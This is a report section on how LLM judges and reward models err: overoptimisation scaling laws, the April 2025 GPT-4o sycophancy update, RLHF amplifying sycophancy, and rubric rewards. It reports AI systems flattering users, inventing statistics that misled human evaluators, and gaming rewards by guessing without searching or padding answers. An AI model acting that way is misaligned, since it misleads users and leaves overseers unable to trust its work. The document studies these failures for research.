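These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can answer far more of the questions. Their scores should be higher if being able to answer a question makes a model better at judging answers to it. Higher scores would be little evidence that models can judge facts that have changed since training, because the right answer to a mathematics problem doesn't change.

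### Knowing the answer and still misjudging

Models that solve more problems are also better judges on average. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a consensus, citing the papers behind several benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But it also reports that when several popular generative reward models judged answers to questions they could solve, they picked the wrong answer between 14.9% and 35.2% of the time, depending on the model. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

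In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, solved the problem this way when asked directly. As a judge, it compared an answer of 10 with one that wrongly halved the 4 in the original point and got (2, 2), with a sum of 4. It praised the second answer's steps, called the correct point wrong, and chose 4.

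For three parts of PPE Correctness, Sun and colleagues report how often models misjudged questions they had solved:

| Model | GPQA | MATH | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.5% | 33.7% | 33.7% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.2% | 15.3% | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after S2J training | 32.5% | 12.1% | 18.7% | 21.1% |

The GPQA column probably overstates the problem, because GPQA's very hard science questions have four options each and a model can get one right by luck. A model that gets 35% right could know as little as 13% of the answers and guess the rest. About six in ten of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and there is no reason to expect it to judge those questions well. The MATH column is better evidence because MATH asks for a worked-out answer, which is much harder to guess. Qwen still misjudged a third of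 the MATH problems it had solved.

Sun and colleagues propose a training method called S2J, short for "solve-to-judge". The model writes its own solution before comparing the two answers, and it earns half a point each for a correct solution and a correct verdict. This raised Qwen's accuracy on PPE Correctness from 56.7% to 65.5%, compared with 62.5% when only the verdict was rewarded. Rewarding only the solution lowered accuracy to 53.4%, so practice at solving problems didn't by itself make the model a better judge. The solution reward also requires a known correct answer. For creative writing and other tasks without one, Sun and colleagues score the solution with a scalar reward model, which brings back the problems of judging taste.

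DeepSeek-GRM made a similar mistake with a programming task. The user defined a number sequence and stated that the program should return [1, 3, 2, 8] for an input of 3. A few lines of arithmetic show that one program returns 11 as the last number and the other correctly returns 8. The model's first critique reported an error in both programs and gave each 8 out of 10. Its next two critiques identified the correct program, and the summed scores favoured it by 27 to 20. Repetition helped because the model could work out the answer and had failed to do so only once. Another thirty critiques would not have helped it judge the cryptocurrency replies, because it could not look up the price.

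In experiments by Sun and colleagues, both weak and strong judge models scored about 95% when the prompt contained the correct answer. Providing the answer would help a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge, but also one that has the knowledge and fails to use it. A developer who sees a reference answer fix a judge's errors therefore still can't tell which problem caused them.

### Legal exams

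An answer key may be less useful when the answer is long and the judge has to apply the key at many points. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the written test for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a full legal judgment. The official examining committee marked the results, and so did GPT-4o, using criteria drawn from the committee's documents.

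| Model that wrote the judgment | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) | Total, committee (of 100) | Total, GPT-4o (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

With a pass mark of 50, all three would have failed on the committee's scores but passed on GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's scores were also within five points of each other, while the committee's best and worst scores were 29 points apart.

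GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis in its prompt, so lacking the answer can't explain all of its errors. For instance, the answer key stated that the contracting authority should pay costs of 18,760 złoty and gave a breakdown. The committee faulted all three judgments for how they handled costs. Bielik's judgment was even dated earlier than the appeal it was deciding, which a reader can notice without knowing any law. But some of the judgments cited provisions that don't exist, and a judge needs the statute to be sure of that, even with a list of correct answers.

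On style and language, by contrast, the scores from GPT-4o and the committee differed by only one point for two of the three judgments. This fits the idea that an evaluator falls back on how a text reads. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the committee members, but that this impression disappeared on closer reading.

Three scripts and one judge model, now an old one, are a small basis for general conclusions about legal grading. The committee also knew that machines had written the judgments, which may have made its marks harsher, though its members denied this. Harshness could explain some lost points on structure or clarity, but it doesn't affect whether a provision exists in the statute book.

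LLM judges do much better on legal questions when they can compare an answer with an official one. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters both marked GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes as correct or incorrect, and they agreed on 88.3%. The judge accepted only about 3% of the answers that the humans rejected, but it rejected 15% of those they accepted, including some that were accurate but less specific than the official answer. So a reference can also make a judge too strict, if the judge treats everything in the official answer as required.

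Newer judges may miss fewer points of law, but that doesn't settle how much each point should count. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports the marks for one answer from a Thai bar exam. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave it 5.5, and Gemini gave it 6. All three models identified the answer's failure to cite Section 1023/1, a good-faith exception that decides the case. The examiner who gave 1 noticed the same omission and thought the answer deserved minimal credit. The one who gave 7 considered the section implicit in the reasoning.

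Everyone in this example had the fact, but the examiners disagreed about how many marks to deduct for a missing citation. That criterion is contested, and no statute book would settle it. The models' marks are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, so a benchmark that used this average as its label would rate the models as accurate, even though no examiner gave the answer a mark between 1 and 7.

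## What happens when a model is trained against these errors

A scoring error that affects very few answers hardly changes a reward model's benchmark accuracy, but optimisation can make those answers the policy's usual behaviour. Suppose one answer in 100 invents precise opening hours for a pharmacy, and the reward model scores such answers above all others. On a benchmark with two answers per prompt, only about 2% of prompts would include one. Users would see an invented answer 15% of the time with best-of-16 sampling and 63% of the time with best-of-100.

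### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

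The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence (the measure of drift from the starting policy), these formulas fit the gold score well, with constants a and b that depend on the proxy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at distance d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more labels raised the peak. The penalty for drift did no more than stopping early would, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

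Random scoring noise can't easily explain the fall in quality. If the noise is normally distributed, independent of quality and as variable as quality itself, quality still rises, but only half as much as the proxy score. A fall requires another kind of error, such as relying on a cue that stops tracking quality in answers unlike the training examples.

The experiment also leaves out the two problems this report is about. One gold model produced all the labels, so there was no disagreement between raters, and its labels counted as correct even when they rested on factual errors. The curve shows the harm from copying the gold model imperfectly. It doesn't include the harm from the gold model's own errors, which even a perfect copy would reproduce.

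### What later work has changed

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for how much additional labels help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the average gain in true quality is at most

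$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so about 2pM of them are relevant, and the labels say nothing about the rest. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so the limit rises very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

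To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score each proxy reached grew roughly with √(log M), and the fit explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that growth is slow than that this exact formula is right. The advice for developers is to let the limit on drift grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Looser limits risk overoptimisation, which ensembles of reward models can reduce.

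Adding noise to the labels, which changed 33.6% of them, led to the same slow growth. But more labels don't correct a mistake that most annotators make in the same direction, and annotators seem prone to such mistakes when a response agrees with the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company believes went wrong.

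OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

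The tests before launch mostly looked good, but none of those that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, while a small group of users liked it, and OpenAI sided with the users. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data the update had added to training. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, even if its advice is bad.

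By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good.

Some of this behaviour involves a contested criterion, since people differ on how much encouragement they want from an adviser. But a thumbs-up only records whether someone liked an answer at the time, not whether they were glad a month later that they followed it.

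### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a policy more sycophantic. They count only agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For a given prompt, sort the policy's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. As in the Pell Grant example, reinforcement learning ideally reweights answers by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β the weight on the penalty for drift, so the odds of agreement change by a simple ratio:

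$$\frac{\text{new odds of agreeing}}{\text{old odds of agreeing}}=\frac{\text{mean of } e^{r/\beta}\text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{mean of } e^{r/\beta}\text{ over correcting answers}}$$

Sycophancy rises exactly when this ratio is above 1. When β is large, optimisation is weak, and the ratio is above 1 if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. As β shrinks, the few highest-scoring answers in each group matter more.

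Suppose the starting policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time. The table shows how often it agrees after training in two imaginary cases. In the second case, most agreeing answers score 1 point below the correcting ones, but 5% score 3 points above.

| β | Agreeing answers all score 0.5 higher | A few agreeing answers score much higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 17% |
| 1 | 29% | 25% |
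| 0.5 | 40% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 97% | Almost 100% |

The Bradley-Terry model learns a reward gap of 0.5 when 62% of annotators prefer the agreeing answer, so a modest majority can turn into near-certainty. In the second case, agreeing answers have a lower average reward. Light training makes the policy less sycophantic, but heavier training with the same reward model reverses the improvement. A developer who tested only the lightly trained version would miss this reversal.

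Best-of-n follows a similar rule. It selects an answer only if the other n − 1 all score lower. If U is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than a given one, then best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by nUⁿ⁻¹ (ignoring ties). With n = 16, an answer at the 95th percentile becomes about seven times as likely, while one at the median is almost never selected. Sycophancy therefore rises if answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones.

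Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators correctly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them in these comparisons is positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. For example, if 60% of annotators choose the agreeing answer in nine pairs but only 1% do in a tenth, the log-odds add up to 9 × 0.41 − 4.60, or about −0.9, so the correcting answers get the higher average reward.

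Annotators may reward agreement with a user who thinks a policy is harmful and also with one who thinks it is harmless, so balancing the topics in the data would not remove this bias. The researchers suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person holds the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's feedback buttons collect labels from the same people who write the prompts.

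To measure how often reward models score agreement with a user's wrong belief above correction, they added wrong beliefs to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as predicted. These reward models therefore scored corrections higher on average for most prompts. Whether training makes a policy more sycophantic overall depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the score gaps.

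All of these questions had correct answers. Sycophancy is harder to define on contested questions, because the user's view may be reasonable. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) ran small tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on questions about values. Both models tended to move towards the user's view and seldom gave principled reasons. The paper cites Shapira and colleagues as showing that any reward model trained on agreement-biased labels will amplify sycophancy. This overstates what they proved, because under heavy optimisation a few very high-scoring corrections can reverse the effect.

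Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user who is wrong. In the first column of the table, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 20% for every β. They prove that the right penalty keeps sycophancy from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. The developer would need a program that detects agreement with false beliefs, and the policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

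### Learning to convince people who cannot check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what training does when evaluators have too little time to check an answer. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning and asked people to judge 250 outputs from before and after training for each set-up. For the passage task, evaluators had three minutes per question, although the average passage takes about 15 minutes to read. For the programming task, the evaluators were programmers, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

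The question task used a reward model trained either on judgements of similar arguments or on general votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming task had too few human judgements to train one, so a program was rewarded for passing the two easiest unit tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in outputs people approved | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
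| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two unit tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the outputs. The evaluators were still careful, using the full three minutes on questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Both versions of the question model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to accept the wrong answer.

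Later work has weakened this as evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage. The policy saw only the beginning, which wasn't enough to determine the answer in about 87% of cases. When they repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Because the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, it could only improve its arguments.

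They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In another run with the other changes but without the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, there was no reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while the reward rises. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy but can't be the whole reason for the reward hacking in the original experiment, as they suggest elsewhere.

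In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents. Their original paper doesn't mention this choice, so readers took the result to be about standard practice. But as a test of a reward model that lacks the facts, the experiment is more relevant than it first appeared. The critics restored the text to the policy and the reward model at the same time, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from better scoring.

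For their critique, Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the original study's three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. About 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that two Llama models became more indifferent to the truth after RLHF.

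### Guessing without searching

Giving the judge the correct answer doesn't help if the policy can earn reward in some other way. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, describes training a language model to answer difficult factual questions by searching the web. The model could make up to 100 tool calls (searches, page downloads or short calculations) before putting its final answer in a marked box. An LLM judge then compared that answer with a known correct one.

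An early version of the reward also included a bonus for producing a boxed answer, whether or not the answer was correct. The policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without any search.

The developers removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls before an answer could earn positive reward. They also dropped training questions that the policy could answer from memory in any of eight attempts, about a quarter of the set. The policy can still run two pointless searches and then answer from memory, because the rule requires only that the calls succeed. Chang and colleagues look for this in the logs but haven't found a way to prevent it through the reward. The finished search stage raised scores on three search benchmarks by 3.0 to 5.4 points, but they report no comparison run showing how much the new rules contributed.

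A similar problem appeared when the model was trained to follow instructions. Once each prompt had about ten added criteria for optional content, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers aimed at satisfying as many of them as possible.

After these experiences, the team trained on the learned reward model's score last and only briefly, with a penalty on long answers, because they consider it the easiest reward to exploit. They left out complex instructions because the reward model couldn't score them reliably. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the trained model's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. An LLM judge picked the winners, so part of the gain may come from preferences that the judge and the reward model share.

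### How much of the blame belongs to the reward model

In all these cases, the policy could raise its score without doing what the developer wanted, and more training made it better at doing so. It is less clear how often a learned reward model was the cause. The Rufus-Air bonus was a fixed rule, and the programming reward in the study by Wen and colleagues was a pair of unit tests. OpenAI calls its account of GPT-4o an "early assessment" and doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) says RLHF would explain the sycophancy it reports, but its evidence comes only from the models' behaviour.

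The best-of-n experiment by Shapira and colleagues gives stronger evidence, because the policy's weights never changed and the reward model alone chose among its answers. The closest equivalent for reinforcement learning is a run in which Wen and colleagues replaced the flawed reward with one for true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

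## Generated principles and rubrics

When a standard is missing or hidden, developers can write it down so that people can read and dispute it. They first wrote such criteria by hand, but since about 2025 they have increasingly had language models write them for each prompt.

### From constitutions to criteria for one prompt

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. Its developers wrote a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model, instead of human annotators, used them to critique and compare answers. Other teams wrote rules for narrower purposes such as safety. Liu and colleagues object that handwritten lists are inflexible, limited in scope and potentially biased.

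A fixed list also suits some prompts badly. For example, "explains its reasoning" is a reasonable criterion for a maths answer but not for a wedding toast. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a proof that for any finite, fixed list of criteria, there is some true standard of quality that the list can't predict at all. The proof doesn't show that any real user holds that standard, but there is also experimental evidence against fixed lists. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a policy trained on generic criteria such as "response is concise" did worse than policies trained on criteria written for each prompt.

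### How self-principled critique tuning works

Self-principled critique tuning, the method behind DeepSeek-GRM, trains one model to write principles for judging answers and to apply them. In a single output, the model lists principles with percentage weights, critiques each answer and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Because it reads the answers before writing the principles, it can focus on what separates the answers, but it could also choose principles that suit an answer it already favours.

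In its instructions, the model is given four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) and is asked to add others that suit the request.

Liu and colleagues first checked whether principles help models without this training. GPT-4o wrote principles and scores four times for each test item, and the researchers kept the principles that led to the right verdict. They then gave them to GPT-4o and to Gemma-2-27B, a smaller open model. The test items came from Chat Hard, a set of deliberately tricky pairs from RewardBench, and IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions.

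| Model and principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, its own | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B, its own | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Self-written principles helped Gemma on Chat Hard but didn't help elsewhere. Filtered principles helped both models, but the researchers selected them using the correct labels, which a developer doesn't have for a new prompt. Even with this advantage, GPT-4o gained less than two points, so a poor choice of principles probably didn't cause most of its errors.

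Training begins with what the paper calls rejective fine-tuning. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, writes three outputs for each prompt and its answers. The researchers discard every output that fails to score the labelled best answer highest, and drop the item as too easy if all three outputs succeed. Because no output succeeds on some hard items, they also use hinted sampling, in which they tell the model which answer is best, ask for one output, and keep it if the scores agree. With a hint, however, the model sometimes took a shortcut in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek-GRM learns to imitate the surviving 186,000 outputs, mixed with about a million examples of general instructions.

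Reinforcement learning follows, on 237,000 items. The reward for an output is

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the labelled best answer gets the highest score}\\-1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When there is only one answer, the output earns +1 for correctly marking it right or wrong. The model writes four outputs for each item, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each output's reward with the average of the four:

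$$\text{advantage}=\frac{\hat r-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If three outputs match the label and one doesn't, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87. The three matching outputs get an advantage of 0.58 each and the other gets −1.73. Every word of an output gets the same advantage, so the principles are rewarded or penalized along with the verdict. No part of the reward measures the quality of the principles themselves. If all four outputs match the label, or none does, the model learns nothing from the item about which principles to prefer.

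After training, a developer can sample several outputs and add up the scores. With k samples, answer i receives

$$S_i^*=\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{i,j}$$

With 32 samples, totals run from 32 to 320, which allows finer distinctions than a single score from 1 to 10. The researchers shuffle the answers before each sample so that a preference for the first position averages out.

Some samples contain bad critiques, so Liu and colleagues trained a meta reward model to filter them out. This scalar model takes the prompt, the answers and one complete output, and predicts whether the output's verdict matches the label. By default, only the higher-scoring half of the outputs counts towards the total. In the number-sequence example, DeepSeek-GRM wrongly found an error in both programs in its first critique. The meta model gave that critique −15.8 and the two sound ones 1.3 and 1.7.

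### What each part contributes

The overall scores below are averages over four benchmarks: RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB.

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one output | 69.9 |
| Without principles | 67.5 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 68.8 |
| Without the filtered outputs from the first stage | 68.7 |
| 8 outputs, summed | 70.6 |
| 32 outputs, summed | 71.0 |
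| 32 outputs, filtered by the meta model | 72.8 |
| Scalar Bradley-Terry model, same language model | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 |

Removing the principles lowers the overall score by 2.4 points, more than removing the filtered outputs or the reinforcement learning does. The drop is 4.0 points on RewardBench and under two on each of the other benchmarks. The trained model's principles also helped GPT-4o, which scored 78.1% on Chat Hard and 58.3% on IFEval with them. These scores are slightly higher than those with principles filtered using the correct labels, so the training taught the model to write better criteria.

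Summing the scores from 32 outputs brought the 27-billion-parameter model to 88.5% on RewardBench, about the same as the 88.4% a 671-billion-parameter version reached with one output. But the larger version was trained on only 50,000 filtered outputs, without reinforcement learning, so the comparison favors the smaller model.

The meta model adds more than the extra samples do, but it changes what the system is good at:

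| Critiques that count, out of 32 | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 60.4% | 69.7% |
| Best 16 | 63.2% | 70.3% |
| Best 8 | 64.7% | 69.1% |
| Best 1 | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Scalar Bradley-Terry model, for comparison | 66.7% | 57.9% |

As the filter gets stricter, the results move towards those of the scalar model, with better judgement of correctness and eventually worse judgement of general quality. This makes sense because the meta model is also a scalar reward model, and when it picks one critique from 32, its scores probably decide many of the verdicts.

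### A principle doesn't supply the fact

DeepSeek-GRM trails its scalar counterpart on PPE Correctness (59.8% against 66.7%), and the results for the benchmark's five parts show where principles fall short:

| Part | DeepSeek-GRM, one output | 32 outputs with meta model | Scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (university subjects) | 64.8% | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| MATH | 68.8% | 70.0% | 73.2% |
| GPQA (hard science) | 55.6% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
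| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 50.1% | 50.8% | 68.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.8% | 70.4% | 66.0% |

DeepSeek-GRM did no better than chance on programming, which accounts for more than half of its deficit. The model can write the principle "the code must be correct" and give it a weight of 40%, but it can't run the code to check. Sampling and filtering helped far more on IFEval, where the prompt states the requirements and a careful reader can check them. The scalar model couldn't run the code either, so its lead on programming must come from patterns it learned in training.

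Neither a better principle nor more sampling can supply an outside fact, such as the pharmacy's opening hours or the price of a cryptocurrency.

### One label per pair hides the disagreement

Suppose the label for the two wedding toasts comes from a vote in which 60% of annotators preferred the one that teases the groom. An output earns +1 if it favours the teasing toast and −1 if it favours the sweet one. The principle "has some comic bite" will appear mostly in outputs that earn +1, and "embarrasses nobody" mostly in those that earn −1, so training makes the model more likely to write the first principle and less likely to write the second. A developer who later reads the critique will see a sensible criterion with a sensible weight, but no sign that 40% of annotators preferred the sweet toast.

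One of the successes that Liu and colleagues present involves this kind of choice. A student asked for an expansive review for a behavioural neuroscience exam, with analogies or metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM gave 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage, and 20% each to clarity and engagement. It scored the answer with the more creative analogies 9 and the other 8, which matched the label. But the lower-scoring answer covered ten topics, while the higher-scoring one covered seven. A student worried about gaps could reasonably give coverage most of the weight and prefer the answer with ten topics, as the scalar model did.

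The four general criteria also build in a preference for detail. Under "level of detail", a very brief answer earns 1 or 2 points and one that covers every aspect earns 9 or 10. Yet length was the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. When a user wants only two sentences, an answer of that length can score well only if the model adds a principle that outweighs the one in its instructions.

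Sampling could in principle expose a disagreement, because the totals would be close if half the outputs favoured each toast. But reinforcement learning works against this by penalising every output that favours the minority's choice. Another remedy is to derive the criteria from each user's profile, but this requires information about the user beyond what the prompt contains.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

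A rubric lists the criteria for one prompt or task, usually as statements that an answer either meets or doesn't. Experts write the most trusted ones. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the medical benchmark HealthBench, and another benchmark took more than ten hours of expert work per task. Training needs rubrics for thousands of prompts, so developers mostly have language models write them.

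Gunjal and colleagues built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o or o3-mini read each question with a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o-mini then marked a small policy's answers against the list during reinforcement learning. The researchers tried two ways to combine the marks. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

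$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not. The weight w_j is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10.

One of their medical examples shows how a weighted sum can go wrong. The question asked is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units for the full correction, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total of 5.3 points.

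Consider an answer that does the calculation correctly and then recommends all 780 units. It loses 1.0 for the dose, 0.7 for not explaining the partial correction and 0.9 for ignoring the risk. If the judge accepts its working, it keeps 2.7 points, or 51%. Now consider a short answer that gives the safe dose, the reason and the warning, but no calculation or patient data. It earns 2.6 points, or 49%. The answer with about five times the recommended dose wins. (A strict judge might also fail its working, since that criterion mentions the adjusted dose, and its score would then be 38%.)

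Implicit aggregation, in which a judge reads the whole rubric and weighs the criteria itself, gave the best results overall, possibly because the judge can treat a dangerous dose as decisive. However, nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria. Labeling criteria by importance didn't help. The policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench with the labels and 38.8% without them.

*Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models on open-ended writing, adds up the marks for each criterion and divides by the maximum. If the judge's output is unusable, the text gets a default reward of 0.4. A policy whose texts usually earned less than that would gain by producing text the judge fails to score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that rubrics can no longer separate good answers from excellent ones when both meet nearly every criterion.

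### Rubrics written by people and by models

To compare sources, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same policy on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different rewards, and tested it on 1,000 others against the physicians' criteria:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
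| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Given a reference answer, a model wrote rubrics that worked about as well as the physicians'. Without one, its rubrics worked about as well as showing the judge the reference answer. In another run, GPT-4o's rubrics reached 34.2% without references, so a stronger model can make up part of the difference from its own knowledge. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers, so the policies may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. On a multiple-choice science test, which is a more independent check, the best rubric method beat direct grading by a relative 7%.

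Model-written rubrics look much worse in a test of judging. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. In many of them, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58% accuracy. Accuracy was 27 points higher with the human rubrics, and giving the judges more computation at test time didn't close the gap.

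The judges often missed requirements that the prompt only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes, and an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents has to avoid jargon. The models tended to list surface features such as format and length instead of these requirements, which a person would think of at once.

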